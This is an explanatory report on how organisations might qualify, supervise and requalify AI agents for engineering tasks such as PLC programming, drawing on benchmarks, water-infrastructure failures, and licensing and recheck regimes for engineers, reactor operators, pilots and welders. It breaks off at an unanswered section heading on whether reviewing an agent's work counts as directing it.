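# Qualification, supervision and requalification of AI agents performing engineering work

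## What does it mean to qualify an AI agent for engineering work?

Qualifying an AI agent for engineering work means deciding, on documented evidence, that the agent may do a particular kind of task. Engineering work here includes both software and physical engineering. Engineering organisations have long made this kind of decision about people. Welders join test pieces before they work on a pressure vessel, airline pilots return to the simulator at fixed intervals, and in many countries only a licensed engineer may sign certain designs. AI agents now write industrial control programs and prepare structural analyses, so the organisations using them must decide which tasks to hand over, who checks the results and when to test the agents again.

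### What agents are and what they do

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans steps and uses tools to carry out a task with limited human direction. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Because the model can only produce text, it writes the name of a tool and the inputs for it, and the software around it runs the tool. The software then adds the result to the text from which the model produces its next step. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or returns control to a person. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) adopts the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The tools might be a compiler, a stress-analysis program or a search of the company's manuals.

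An ordinary engineering tool, such as a compiler, helps with a step that a person is already carrying out. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (Alenezi, 2026) describes an agent as accepting an intent, planning the steps and returning a candidate result for review. With an agent, the engineer spends less time producing the work and more time specifying and verifying it.

In control software, for example, Siemens sells an agent that writes programs for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that read sensors and switch motors, pumps and valves. The agent also builds operator screens and configures devices, all within Siemens's engineering platform. It checks its output against the project's requirements and revises it before an engineer reviews it. The product became generally available on April 20, 2026, according to Motion and Mechatronics' *Siemens Launches the Eigen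 Engineering Agent* (2026). Siemens piloted it with more than 100 companies in 19 countries and advertises work done two to five times faster than by hand, but its announcement does not explain how it measured this.

The physical example comes from GKN Aerospace, a maker of jet-engine components, where Pradas-Gómez and colleagues had an agent prepare load data for a strength analysis of a turbine rear structure. The data differed from the previous delivery in four ways: a new file format, imperial instead of metric units, new names for the points where the loads act, and an instruction to multiply certain forces by 1.04. The changes to the units and forces were dangerous because a conventional script would have run without an error and produced wrong loads. The agent read the company's written procedure, found all four differences, proposed a plan and wrote a script that called the company's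 own loads-processing tool. It passed all ten repeat runs, but each run had the same four differences, so the result is good evidence of consistency on one scenario and much weaker evidence of how the agent would handle the next delivery.

### Why the unit is a configuration and a task

Qualification is an organisation's documented decision, based on evidence, that a given configuration of an AI agent may do a given kind of task. The configuration is everything that fixes how the agent behaves: the model version, its instructions, its tools and permissions, its memory and the software that runs it. The authorised scope is the set of tasks, systems and conditions that the decision covers.

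A certification is a statement by an outside body that an agent or its maker meets a published standard. A licence is legal permission from a public authority to practise, which the authority can restrict or withdraw. A licensed engineer who seals a design must have had responsible charge of it, meaning direct control and personal supervision. An organisation can qualify an agent that has neither a certificate nor a licence, and it must still decide whether a certified agent suits its own plant.

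A model's results depend heavily on the task, so qualifying it once for every use would be unreliable, although far cheaper. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing PLC programs for 100 tasks. The programs ran against a simulated plant in which commands moved devices and sensors registered the devices' new positions. The difficulty of a task depended on how far its control dependencies reached. Easy tasks stayed within one basic function, medium tasks linked several functions of a single job, and hard tasks coordinated independent jobs that shared equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of easy cases, 84% of medium cases and 24.5% of hard ones. An organisation that had qualified it for "PLC programming" on easy and medium tasks alone would have greatly overestimated its success on hard ones.

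Results also changed when the same model ran inside different software. Kim and colleagues put GPT-5.5 inside four published workflows that generate a program and then verify it. On medium-difficulty material handling, the model alone succeeded in 82 of 96 cases; with one workflow it succeeded in 91, and with another in 69. On hard motion-control tasks, the model alone succeeded in 11 of 48 cases, two workflows in 6 each, and the other two in none. The groups are small, Kim and colleagues had to adapt the workflows to their benchmark, the tasks imitate manufacturing equipment, and stronger models than GPT-5.5 are now available. These limitations don't justify qualifying a model in general, since extra verification steps, which one would expect to help, sometimes made results worse.

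Information about the site is also part of the configuration. In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026) built an agent for a demonstration plant that sorts metal discs by colour. They gave it the plant's list of signals and labels, but also had to explain where the disc magazines stood, what each sensor reading meant and which way the conveyor ran. An agent that performs well with such a description may fail at another plant if it isn't given one.

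A model's general scores can still be enough to rule out a candidate, but accepting one requires evidence about the configuration and the task. In the PLCWorld tests, the older GPT-4o succeeded in about a tenth of the easy cases and almost none of the others, so nobody would need a site-specific trial to reject it.

### Checking the work and qualifying the worker

An organisation can gain confidence in engineering work by checking the work itself or by establishing beforehand that whoever does it is competent. Most organisations do both, for people and machines alike, because each method can catch problems that the other misses.

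A check can catch only the errors it looks for. Kim and colleagues first passed every program through a basic check of its format and its input and output signals. Of the GPT-5.5 cases that passed, 37% then failed the task or broke a safety rule in the simulated plant. More thorough checks can fail too. One of the workflows wrote both a program to release a workpiece onto a receiver and the properties used to verify that program. Both the program and the properties required confirmation of receipt before release, but in the plant the release had to come first, so the program passed verification and then waited forever. This is a correlated failure, in which an agent and its checker make the same error because of a shared cause.

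A reviewer cannot tell from a correct program whether the agent opened files it should not have opened or first tried the change on a live controller. Qualification can test for such behaviour, but it assesses the agent on a class of tasks, so it cannot establish that a particular program is correct. An agent that succeeds in 84% of cases still fails in 16%, and the qualification record cannot show which cases those are.

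Qualifying an agent and reviewing its work can prevent more errors together than either does alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent gets 10 changes in 100 wrong and a reviewer catches 8 of them, letting 2 through. If the organisation requires an agent that gets only 2 in 100 wrong, and the reviewer still catches four errors in five, 0.4 bad changes in 100 get through, or one in 250. Assuming the same catch rate may be optimistic, because the remaining errors could be subtler and people who seldom find mistakes tend to look less carefully.

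Checking takes some effort on every piece of work, while qualification takes a lot of effort at the start and again after each change. The balance between them is a choice. In the GKN trial, two engineers reached the same correct output in different ways: one approved the agent's plan and inspected the results at the end, while the other asked for one step at a time and examined each before going on.

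These activities form a cycle. The organisation qualifies a configuration for a defined scope, and people then supervise its work, checking more of it when the risk is higher. When something goes wrong, they suspend the agent if necessary and investigate the instructions, tools and reviewers as well as the model. Based on the findings, they may narrow the scope or change the configuration. The organisation requalifies the agent by testing it again after an incident, a change, a set time or a period of disuse. Someone must also decide whether a suspended agent can return to service, and record the evidence supporting its return.

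### An example: the pumping stations

A hypothetical contractor maintains the control software for a water utility's pumping stations and wants an AI agent to write and test changes to it. The agent would change the program that runs the pumps rather than run the pumps itself, and the program would repeat any mistake the agent made until somebody noticed.

The core logic is short. In one City of Winnipeg specification, the controller starts a lead pump when water in the station's well reaches one level, starts a second pump at the next level, and stops each pump at its own low level. A station that fills a reservoir instead starts pumping when the reservoir is low and stops when it is high. Much of the danger lies in the surrounding logic for alarms, emergency cut-offs and links to other stations.

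In January 2023 a reservoir in Lewiston, Idaho, burst and released more than 3 million gallons of water. According to a city report described in the Lewiston Tribune's *Reservoir failure linked to software*, a subcontractor's employee had unplugged and reconnected a network cable while troubleshooting, and the water-level reading froze at its last value. The system kept calling for water, and no alarm sounded because the frozen reading looked normal. The flood damaged homes and businesses, the city received 65 claims, and most customers had to boil their water for about a week. The city's emergency declaration said more than 24,000 residents were without safe drinking water (Lewiston Tribune, 2023). This account of the cause comes from the city's internal review; a third-party investigation was still incomplete that August. The failure suggests that the contractor should test what the program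 does when a reading stops changing.

A small edit can disable a protection. At Taum Sauk, a pumped-storage power plant in Missouri, two sensors near the top of the upper reservoir were meant to stop the pumps if water reached them. FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by staff of the US federal energy regulator, records that a programming change required both sensors, rather than either one, to be wet before the pumps would stop. If each sensor independently fails once in 100 demands, the original arrangement fails once in 10,000, when both sensors fail together. The altered one fails whenever at least one sensor does, about once in 50, or roughly 200 times as often. The reservoir overflowed and breached in December 2005. The sensors also stood higher than the lowest point of the wall, so they would have reacted too late even without the edit.

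Water can also become unsafe without a flood. At a treatment plant in Pflugerville, Texas, a filter unit lost pressure at 0.35 pounds per square inch per minute in a test with a limit of 0.33, but the software recorded a pass and put the unit back into production. Community Impact's *DCS Engineering coding error responsible for Pflugerville water treatment violation* (2020) traced the fault to a contractor's code. Pumping stations carry a related risk because untreated groundwater can enter the pipes when pressure drops. The FBI warned of this after attackers tampered with US water systems in July 2026, according to the security company LevelBlue.

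The people at risk are therefore mostly the utility's customers and neighbours, who have no say in how the contractor writes its software. Operators who must run the stations by hand when the program fails are also at risk, as is a mechanic working on a pump that a faulty program might start.

Official guidance sets some limits on what the contractor should hand over to the agent. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with other US agencies and partners in six countries, says LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for systems that control physical equipment. It also advises operators to test AI systems away from the live plant first, and to add points of human intervention where AI updates control logic. It is debatable whether drafting code for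 an engineer to approve counts as a safety decision, but rewriting the code for an emergency cut-off comes close enough that the contractor would do well to leave it to people at first.

Kersting and Benndorf offer a practical way to stage the rest. Their agent has four levels of access, namely advice, writing code, compiling it and deploying it to the controller, and the engineer must trigger compilation and deployment. They demonstrated the scheme on a single small plant and have yet to measure its effect, but the principle is sound: errors cost least where nothing at the station changes. Applied to the pumping stations, with the task's difficulty taken into account, it gives an order like this:

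| Task | Likely result of an error | At the start |
|---|---|---|
| Explain existing programs and trace which alarms depend on which sensor | An engineer is misinformed | Agent, with spot checks |
| Write tests and run them on a simulator | A fault goes unnoticed | Agent; an engineer reviews the list of tests |
| Draft a change to a single pump's logic on a copy of the program | A faulty change reaches review | Agent, after a trial period; an engineer reviews every change |
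| Change logic shared between stations, alarms or emergency cut-offs | Overflow, lost pressure or a disabled protection | Engineer |
| Load a program onto a live controller | Immediate effect on the water supply | Engineer |

Testing is usually the safest task to delegate, but if the same agent later writes both a change and its tests, one misunderstanding can cause errors in both. An engineer should therefore decide what the tests must cover, including frozen sensor readings.

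The contractor's first authorised scope might then cover one named configuration of the agent, working on copies of the programs for stations with one make of controller. The agent could explain code and write tests and, after the trial period, draft single-pump changes. It would have no password for the live network. A written instruction to stay off that network would be a weaker safeguard, because it would work only if the agent followed it every time.

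## How are human engineers and operators qualified, supervised and rechecked?

The engineer who reviews the agent's changes at the pumping stations has also had to demonstrate competence. How recently someone has done so depends on their occupation. A US professional engineer passes two examinations, usually early in a career, and may never take another. A nuclear reactor operator takes an operating test every year, and an airline captain must complete a flying check or a simulator course every six months. An organisation that wants to treat its agents like its skilled staff therefore has several quite different systems to copy.

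### Becoming a professional engineer

Each U.S. state licenses engineers through its own board. The boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the examinations and publishes a model statute for states to adopt or adapt. The NCEES *Model Law* (2023) requires a degree, four years of experience, two examinations and five references.

The degree normally comes from an engineering programme accredited by ABET, the US accrediting body for technical courses. Graduates of other programmes must show that their education meets an NCEES standard. At its 2024 meeting, NCEES voted to draft wording that would also accept degrees in engineering technology, which are more applied (NCEES, 2025).

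Students can take the first licensing examination, Fundamentals of Engineering (FE), in their final year. It covers basic engineering principles, and graduates who pass it and hold the right degree become "engineer interns". *Exploring the past and future of engineering licensure* (Zoutewelle, 2024) reports that boards in the north-eastern states gave the first uniform version in 1955 and that a national one followed ten years later. Colonel William Spann, who helped lead the discussions beforehand, doubted that a written examination could be the only measure of an engineer's competence.

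The four years of experience are meant to supply what the examination cannot. NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022), the companion to the model statute, require this experience to be "progressive", meaning that the quality of the work and the applicant's responsibility for it must increase. A licensed engineer should supervise the work, and an applicant whose supervisor was not licensed must explain why the experience should count. A master's degree can replace one of the four years, and a doctorate can replace two if the applicant has passed the FE exam.

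The contractor similarly plans to give its agent easier tasks first and harder ones after a trial period. But a human apprenticeship produces much less precise evidence than such a trial could. The board receives a description of the applicant's projects and the opinions of people who saw the work, but no count of the designs the applicant got wrong.

The other examination, Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE), covers applied work in a chosen field. Nogle (2025), in *Engineering Forum*, listed 30 versions in 16 disciplines. The civil engineering version is a closed-book computer test of 80 questions that takes up to nine hours including a break, according to ENR's *Civil Engineer License Exam Update Focuses on Specializations*. NCEES generally revises the test's content every five to seven years. For the latest revision, a panel of engineers and a testing specialist drew up a survey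 asking practitioners how important each topic was to competent practice. This ties the questions to the job, although answering them is still very different from doing design work.

Candidates traditionally took the PE exam after completing their required experience, but some states have relaxed that order. LGWM's *Georgia Restructures Professional Engineer Licensure Path with Passage of Senate Bill 125* reports that since July 2025 Georgia has let candidates take both examinations first, though they still need the experience to get a licence.

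The application also includes five references, at least three of which should come from licensed engineers, or others the board accepts, who know the applicant's engineering work personally. The Model Rules exclude relatives and current board members. References can cover years of conduct that no examination could sample, but applicants choose their own referees. States also disagree about how much references add. In a comparison of neighbouring states' rules, the Wisconsin Legislature noted that Iowa requires five references, while Michigan dropped the requirement in 2017. Michigan still requires someone to verify the applicant's experience.

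### Keeping the licence

A licensed engineer can seal documents, such as drawings and reports, with a stamp or its electronic equivalent. The seal and a signature together identify the engineer who takes responsibility for the document. Under the Model Rules, engineers may seal only work within their competence that they directed themselves.

Engineers largely decide for themselves where their competence ends. The Model Law allows a board to license people in a named discipline, but many boards issue a general licence. A civil engineer with a general licence who takes on an electrical design without being qualified for it breaks the rules of conduct, but the licence doesn't prevent the attempt. The scope that the contractor defined for an agent on the pumping stations is much narrower and doesn't depend on the agent's judgement of its own ability.

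Licences expire, and engineers usually renew them by paying a fee and, in most states, reporting continuing education, commonly fifteen hours a year. Courses can keep an engineer up to date with codes and methods, but attendance is weak evidence that the engineer can apply what was taught. The Model Law lets boards demand a demonstration of continuing competence, so a state could ask for more than course hours.

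In practice, engineers have to pass the examinations only when they first get licensed. The Model Rules let a licensed engineer sit either one again "for record purposes", and failing it "will in no way affect current licensure". This is defensible because a 55-year-old specialist may have forgotten the thermodynamics in a general examination and still be excellent at the work. But it also means the system provides little information about whether an engineer's skill has declined unless somebody complains.

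A licensing board can investigate an engineer and then reprimand, fine, suspend or put the engineer on probation, or revoke the licence. It can also use narrower remedies. In North Carolina, the board can restrict an engineer's area of practice or require more education or re-examination, according to *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026). These narrower remedies are closest to what an organisation would do with an AI agent that had failed at one kind of task but still performed well at others.

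Such cases are rare. Evans, an official of the North Carolina board, counted 164 in the 2025 fiscal year, 29% of them against professional engineers. That is roughly one case for every 700 of the approximately 34,000 professional engineers registered with the board. Members of the public brought 40% of all cases, and the board brought 12%. Twenty-eight of the people or firms involved had 42 earlier disciplinary actions between them. The figures don't show whether complaints are rare because most engineering is sound or because clients seldom recognise a bad design before it fails.

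### Responsible charge

The main continuing safeguard is responsible charge, which the Model Law defines as direct control and personal supervision of the work. Drafters, junior engineers and analysts do not need their own licence if a licensed engineer directs them in this way.

State rules describe what direction involves. In Evans's account of the North Carolina rule, the engineer must have the authority to change or reject both work in progress and the final product, and must exercise it throughout development. The engineer must also know the project's scope and limitations, be able to answer questions about the decisions made, and keep the calculations and other records. In a dispute, the engineer bears the burden of demonstrating responsible charge. The Nebraska Administrative Code's *Direct Supervision of Work* likewise calls for continuous examination, communication and direction.

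The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) states that an engineer who reviews documents after they are prepared, without involvement in the design, has not been in responsible charge. Engineering decisions must come from the licensed engineer or from people under that engineer's direction and control.

Suppose, for example, that the drawings for a new pumping station show two pumps and state the peak flow they must handle. A reviewer can confirm that the pumps are large enough for that flow. But if the designer took the figure from a survey that predates a new housing estate, the drawings may not show the mistake. An engineer directing the work could have asked where the figure came from before anyone sized a pump. Once the drawings are complete, correcting such an assumption means redoing most of the job, which discourages people from questioning it.

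An engineer who has guided a design from the start may share its mistaken assumptions, and an outsider who sees only the result may notice problems the team no longer sees. That is a good reason to add an independent review, which the rule permits. The seal should still come from the engineer who guided the design, because it identifies the person who controlled the decisions and can explain them.

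Until May 2024, North Carolina engineers could exercise responsible charge only over their own employees, according to NC Construction News' *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed*. The amended rule instead requires the engineer to have knowledge and control of the work, and the board now applies the same requirement when an engineer uses AI. Neither the Model Law's definition nor Evans's list of duties caps how much work one engineer may direct. With human subordinates, the limit has largely been how much a team can draw in a week.

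### Engineers who need no licence

Many American engineers never apply for a licence. Most states exempt engineers who work for a manufacturer on its own products, though the wording of this "industrial exemption" varies. An engineer can therefore spend a career designing car brakes or factory machinery without taking either licensing examination. The employer decides who is competent, and outside controls apply mainly to the product, through safety regulations, testing and liability for defects. Aviation regulators, for example, must approve an airliner's design whether or not its designers hold licences.

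A contractor that sells its services to a water utility may need a licensed engineer to change a program that controls when pumps stop, depending on the state and the change. The Model Law's definition of engineering practice includes the design of processes and systems that could affect public health and safety, and such a program could well fall within it.

Software engineering briefly had its own PE licensing exam. *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (NSPE, 2018) reports that NSPE, two IEEE organisations and the Texas licensing board developed the exam, which NCEES first offered in 2013. The first five annual sittings drew 81 candidates in total, and only 19 people registered for April 2018.

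NCEES policy requires a review of any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. In January 2018 the responsible committee recommended discontinuing the exam, and the board of directors agreed the next month. NCEES gave the low number of candidates as the reason and held the last sitting in April 2019.

Part of the explanation lies in the route to the examination rather than the examination itself. IEEE-USA, the institute's American arm, pointed out that candidates first had to pass the FE exam, for which many competent software engineers had the wrong background. A computer science graduate may never have studied the physical sciences that general engineering degrees include. The industrial exemption probably mattered as well, since few employers of programmers asked for a licence and engineers had little to gain from getting one. The episode suggests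 that a credential fails when nobody requires it. It is much weaker evidence that software competence cannot be examined, though it is sometimes taken as proof of this. Software engineers with the right background can still take the PE exam in electrical and computer engineering, which covers software for embedded systems.

### Reactor operators

People who operate dangerous equipment face stricter rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each person who works the controls of a reactor. Under the *Licenses* subpart of Part 55 of the Code of Federal Regulations (text current in August 2026), the licence covers only specified controls at one facility, so an operator cannot use it at another plant, even one with a similar reactor. The licence expires after six years, or sooner if the operator leaves the company that runs the plant.

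Initial applicants take a written examination and an operating test. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Re-applications* section allows someone who fails to apply again after two months, with a signed statement from the prospective employer detailing the extra training. After a second failure, the wait is six months.

Licensed operators then go through repeated cycles of training and testing, each of which must last no more than 24 months. Each cycle includes a comprehensive written examination, and operators take an operating test annually. NRC (2024) interprets "annually" as at least once in every calendar year, so an operator tested in January of one year and December of the next satisfies the rule with a gap of almost two years.

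The operating test requires operators to perform a sample of the actions their job demands, often on a control room simulator. The training includes events that most operators will never meet at work. In the standard programme, they practise responding to a loss of coolant or of electrical power every year, and to a stuck control rod or a broken steam line every two years. Plants may substitute their own programme, based on a systematic analysis of the job, if the NRC approves it. The rarity of such events is a strong argument for simulators in general. An operator could work for decades without a serious leak, so a perfect record on shift gives almost no information about how that operator would handle one.

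To stay active, an operator at a power reactor must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under the direction of a qualified operator before resuming their duties, including a full tour of the plant and the procedures for handing over a shift. The tour makes sense because the plant may have changed in the meantime. For the same reason, the standard training programme keeps operators informed of changes to the plant's design and procedures.

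The company that runs the plant does most of this testing itself. The NRC approves the programme, can ask for copies of the tests and can give the tests itself instead. It also inspects each plant's requalification programme, generally every other year according to the NRC's *Oversight Program* page. This arrangement means that the examiners know the plant, but also that an employer is testing staff whom it needs on shift.

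Newer rules for commercial reactors, known as Part 53, deal with this conflict more firmly. The NRC *may* require more training before an operator who fails the older requalification tests returns. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Training, examination, and proficiency program* section requires the company to remove an operator who fails or doesn't finish the examination until the operator has completed any necessary training and passed a retake. The company must let an NRC representative attend.

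Part 53 also sets standards for examinations and simulators. An examination counts as compromised if any activity, intentional or not, affected its consistent administration or would have done so had nobody detected it. An examiner who accidentally reveals a question has therefore compromised the examination. The simulator's models must replicate the plant's most recent fuel load, and the company must test the simulator's performance throughout its life and either correct any discrepancies or justify leaving them. An operator who practises on an outdated simulator could pass by learning responses that are wrong for the real reactor. An agent tested on an outdated copy of a pumping station could pass in the same way.

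### Airline pilots

Airline pilots have the shortest intervals between checks. The airline rules in the Code of Federal Regulations require a captain to have passed a proficiency check in the relevant type of aircraft within the preceding 12 calendar months, and to have completed either another check or an approved simulator course within the preceding six. Other pilots need a check or simulator training every 12 months, and a check or a course that simulates a complete airline flight every 24 months. Many large airlines use an alternative programme approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has its own schedule.

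The proficiency check covers a prescribed set of manoeuvres and can take place in a simulator. Captains also take a line check every 12 months, in which an examiner watches them perform their normal duties on at least one flight over a typical route. The two checks complement each other. Pilots can practise an engine failure safely in a simulator, while an examiner on an ordinary flight can notice habits that a pilot might suppress in a session devoted to emergencies. Captains may still behave somewhat better than usual during a line check, because they know the examiner is in the cockpit.

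In aviation, the examiners are "check pilots", whom the FAA approves for their knowledge, experience and demonstrated ability to evaluate others. According to the FAA's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024), they confirm that pilots meet the standard for a particular aircraft before leaving training and continue to meet it in service. An organisation testing an agent should likewise ask what qualifies its reviewers to recognise a bad result.

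A pilot who fails a manoeuvre can receive extra training during the check and try again. A pilot who still cannot perform satisfactorily may not fly for the airline until they pass a check. Allowing another attempt makes sense when the aim is to return a competent pilot to work, but it makes the pass rate a poor measure of how often pilots get the manoeuvre right the first time. First attempts matter because pilots have only one in an emergency.

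Qualification can also depend on recent practice. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* section on recent experience, a pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the preceding 90 days. A pilot who lapses must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and an instrument landing in the lowest permitted visibility. Requalifying is therefore more demanding than the routine flying that would have prevented the lapse.

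New pilots who have passed their tests still work under restrictions, which are lifted as they gain experience. First officers newly trained on a jet fly their first hours after initial training, typically 25, under a check pilot. If a first officer has fewer than 100 hours in the type, the captain must make the takeoffs and landings at designated difficult airports and in conditions such as low visibility, a slippery runway or a strong crosswind, unless the captain is a check pilot. An airline also generally may not pair two pilots who both have fewer than 75 hours in the type.

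### Welders

To qualify, a welder makes a weld and an examiner tries to break it. For certain low-stress gas pipes, the Code of Federal Regulations' appendix *Qualification of Welders for Low Stress Level Pipe* describes a test weld on a fixed horizontal pipe, so the welder must do part of it overhead. The examiner cuts the weld into four strips and bends them. The weld fails if two or more strips crack beyond a permitted length.

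Under the main American codes for pressure vessels and structural steel, a welder's qualification lasts indefinitely unless the welder goes more than six months without using the process. An employer must also retest a welder when there is reason to question the welder's ability. The Fabricator's *Arc Welding 101* compared the codes and found that none sets a minimum number of hours, so a few minutes' work every five months could keep a qualification valid on paper for decades. The API 1104 pipeline standard has no six-month limit, but it too requires a retest when a welder's ability is in doubt.

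Federal pipeline rules also use tests of actual welds to recheck welders. For pipelines that carry oil and other hazardous liquids, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Welders and welding operators* section requires that, within the preceding six calendar months, a welder has used the welding process and had one weld tested and found acceptable. The Code's *Limitations on welders and welding operators* section lets welders with the low-stress gas qualification either repeat their test each year or have a production weld cut out and tested twice a year.

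If an inspector chooses a production weld to cut out and test after it is finished, the welder cannot have taken special care over it, as they could in a scheduled test. An organisation can check an agent in a similar way by having an engineer review randomly selected finished jobs in depth. However, a weld is unusually easy to judge because bending it reveals most of what matters. There is no equivalent test for a control program or a structural design that is both quick and nearly complete.

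### Does licensing improve the work?

Researchers cannot easily tell whether these requirements make the public safer. Licensed engineers might do better work than unlicensed ones only because careful people are more likely to apply for licences, or because the two groups do different jobs. It would be fairer to compare how results change in states that change a rule with how they change over the same period in states that keep it.

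State rules vary enough to make such comparisons possible. Researchers could test the effects of Michigan's removal of the five references and Georgia's change to the order of the examinations. But each changed only a small part of the route to a licence, so even a clear result would be little evidence about licensing as a whole.

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) found no such gain on a large online platform through which people hire tradespeople such as plumbers and electricians. Customers gave much more weight to prices and reviews than to whether the platform had verified a licence. Across states and occupations, stricter licensing was associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with better customer ratings or a greater likelihood that customers would use the platform again. Ratings are a poor guide to hidden dangers, though,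 because a householder can tell whether an electrician arrived on time and whether the lights work, but would not usually know about an unsafe connection inside the wall.

Any benefit of licensing would have to outweigh its drawbacks. Most applicants need a four-year degree and four years of experience before they can get a licence, and a rule that keeps some capable people out could leave clients with fewer engineers to choose from and higher fees. Requirements that don't fit the work make this worse. For example, a competent programmer might have spent months learning physical science for the FE exam without writing any safer programs as a result.

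Retesting intervals are harder still to evaluate. US experience under the Part 55 rules cannot show whether testing reactor operators every year prevents more accidents than testing them every three years, because all of those operators follow the same annual rule. The intervals in the regulations are best read as experienced regulators' judgement about how often to retest people, which may not apply to AI agents.

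Direct tests of performance are useful because a test that resembles the job indicates how well the worker can do it, and a recent test indicates whether they still can. The tests given to operators, pilots and pipeline welders resemble the job more closely and are more recent than engineers' examinations, so they are better models for qualifying an AI agent. Responsible charge remains the more useful model for supervising an agent's work.

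| Regime | What it tests | How often | What triggers a retest or renewed supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional engineer | Knowledge, in two written exams; referees vouch for experience | Once; continuing education afterwards in most states | A disciplinary order from the board |
| Reactor operator | Knowledge of the plant; handling of normal and emergency conditions | Written exam in each cycle of up to 24 months; operating test every calendar year | A failed test; too few shifts in a quarter, which requires 40 supervised hours |
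| Airline captain | Prescribed manoeuvres; an ordinary flight | Proficiency check every 12 months, with a check or simulator course every 6; line check every 12 | A failed check; fewer than three takeoffs and landings in 90 days |
| Other airline pilots | Prescribed manoeuvres or simulator training | Check or simulator training every 12 months; check or simulated airline flight every 24 | Same as for captains |
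| Welder, pressure vessels and structural steel | A test weld | Once, while the process stays in use | More than six months without using the process; doubt about ability |
| Welder, hazardous-liquid pipelines | A test weld, then further welds | One accepted weld every 6 months | No use of the process, or no accepted weld, in 6 months |

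## Who is responsible when an AI agent does the engineering?

If the agent at the pumping stations drafts a faulty change and a licensed engineer seals it, the licensing board will hold the engineer responsible. The agent has no licence to suspend, and the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) states that AI "cannot be held accountable". A court would decide separately who pays for a flooded house, and it could hold the contractor and the agent's vendor liable as well as the engineer.

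### How licensing boards apply their rules to AI

Licensing boards have mostly applied their existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors declined a request for a formal opinion on AI software because it found that state law and its own rules already covered the subject. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent engineers a position statement from NCEES in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), but noted that the statement was not part of Idaho's law or rules.

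The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors gave more detailed instructions in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. The guidelines start from responsible charge, so an engineer who uses AI must control the work directly, oversee all input to the AI, and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

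An engineer's direct control applies to work in progress as well as the finished product, as it does with human subordinates. But an agent may finish a job in one run, leaving no work in progress to examine unless the engineer sets stopping points. For example, the contractor could require its agent to submit a plan for approval before editing a pump program.

An agent's inputs are harder to oversee than those of a conventional design program. The guidelines allow engineers to use only data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete. An engineer types the figures into a design program, but an agent may search the utility's archive itself and pick an obsolete pump specification. The contractor could comply by giving the agent access only to a folder of checked documents and logging which ones it opens.

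The guidelines also call for records of inputs, outputs, calculations and validation procedures, which could decide a dispute over responsible charge. An agent can log every command it runs, but the log doesn't show that anyone read it, so the engineers should also note what they questioned and why they accepted the result.

Under the guidelines, engineers should not use AI on a project unless their own education and experience already make them competent to do the work. The Texas board takes the same position. This rules out using an agent to take on work in an unfamiliar field, which is one of the most tempting uses.

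### Must the engineer be able to do the work without AI?

An engineer who can reproduce the agent's output can judge it independently. Someone who could size a pump without AI can usually tell when the agent's answer is implausible, and can defend the choice to a client without repeating the agent's explanation. They can also maintain the design if the vendor withdraws the model.

Reproducing the output should mean that the engineer could reach a result that meets the same requirements and explain any important differences. Requiring an identical document would not make sense, because even the agent might not repeat its own work exactly. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) warns that some AI systems give different outputs for the same input.

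The engineer does not have to calculate by hand either. In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (Wilke, 2026), nine AI agents analysed the strength of a steel shelf bracket from a single photograph. They divided the bracket into a mesh with 171,504 points, too many for anyone to solve on paper. But the guidelines exclude only AI programs, so an engineer could repeat the analysis with ordinary simulation software.

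The amount of work is a bigger obstacle than the size of any one calculation. Wilke's agents took 22 minutes to produce a report that Wilke estimates would take a person two to four days. At that rate, they could produce 21 reports in an eight-hour day, and one engineer would need 42 to 84 working days to redo them. The engineer could reproduce any one report but not all of them. The guidelines call for the ability to reproduce results and for actual reproduction only "if necessary". Redoing a sample could therefore satisfy them, although the engineer would still have to review the rest.

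A single task can also be too large for one person to redo. An engineer could not repeat an agent's search through thousands of candidate structures, but could use conventional software to check that the chosen one is strong and stable enough. Control software often can't be checked this easily. If an agent rewrote the programs for 40 linked pumping stations at once, checking every interaction could take as long as writing the programs. The engineer should divide such a job into parts small enough to redo, or refuse to seal the result. Read this way, the North Carolina requirement is workable and usefully limits how much an engineer can delegate as a single task.

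Canadian regulators have similar expectations but express them differently. Engineers and Geoscientists BC, which regulates the professions in British Columbia, suggests that professionals assessing risk consider, among other questions, whether they could produce the same result by conventional methods. Ontario's regulator has adopted the same advice, but it also tells engineers not to rely on AI in projects with safety or environmental risks unless they understand the processes and reasoning behind the output. Taken literally, this could rule out large language models on such projects, because even their developers only partly understand how they work.

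PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, handles this difficulty better. It accepts that engineers may be unable to inspect a language model's internal logic or trace its training data, so it requires closer human review and independent verification of the output. Engineers must also test a tool on problems with known answers, check how its results change with the inputs, and record where it fails. They cannot use the software as a defence in a disciplinary case.

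### Does reviewing an agent's work count as directing it?

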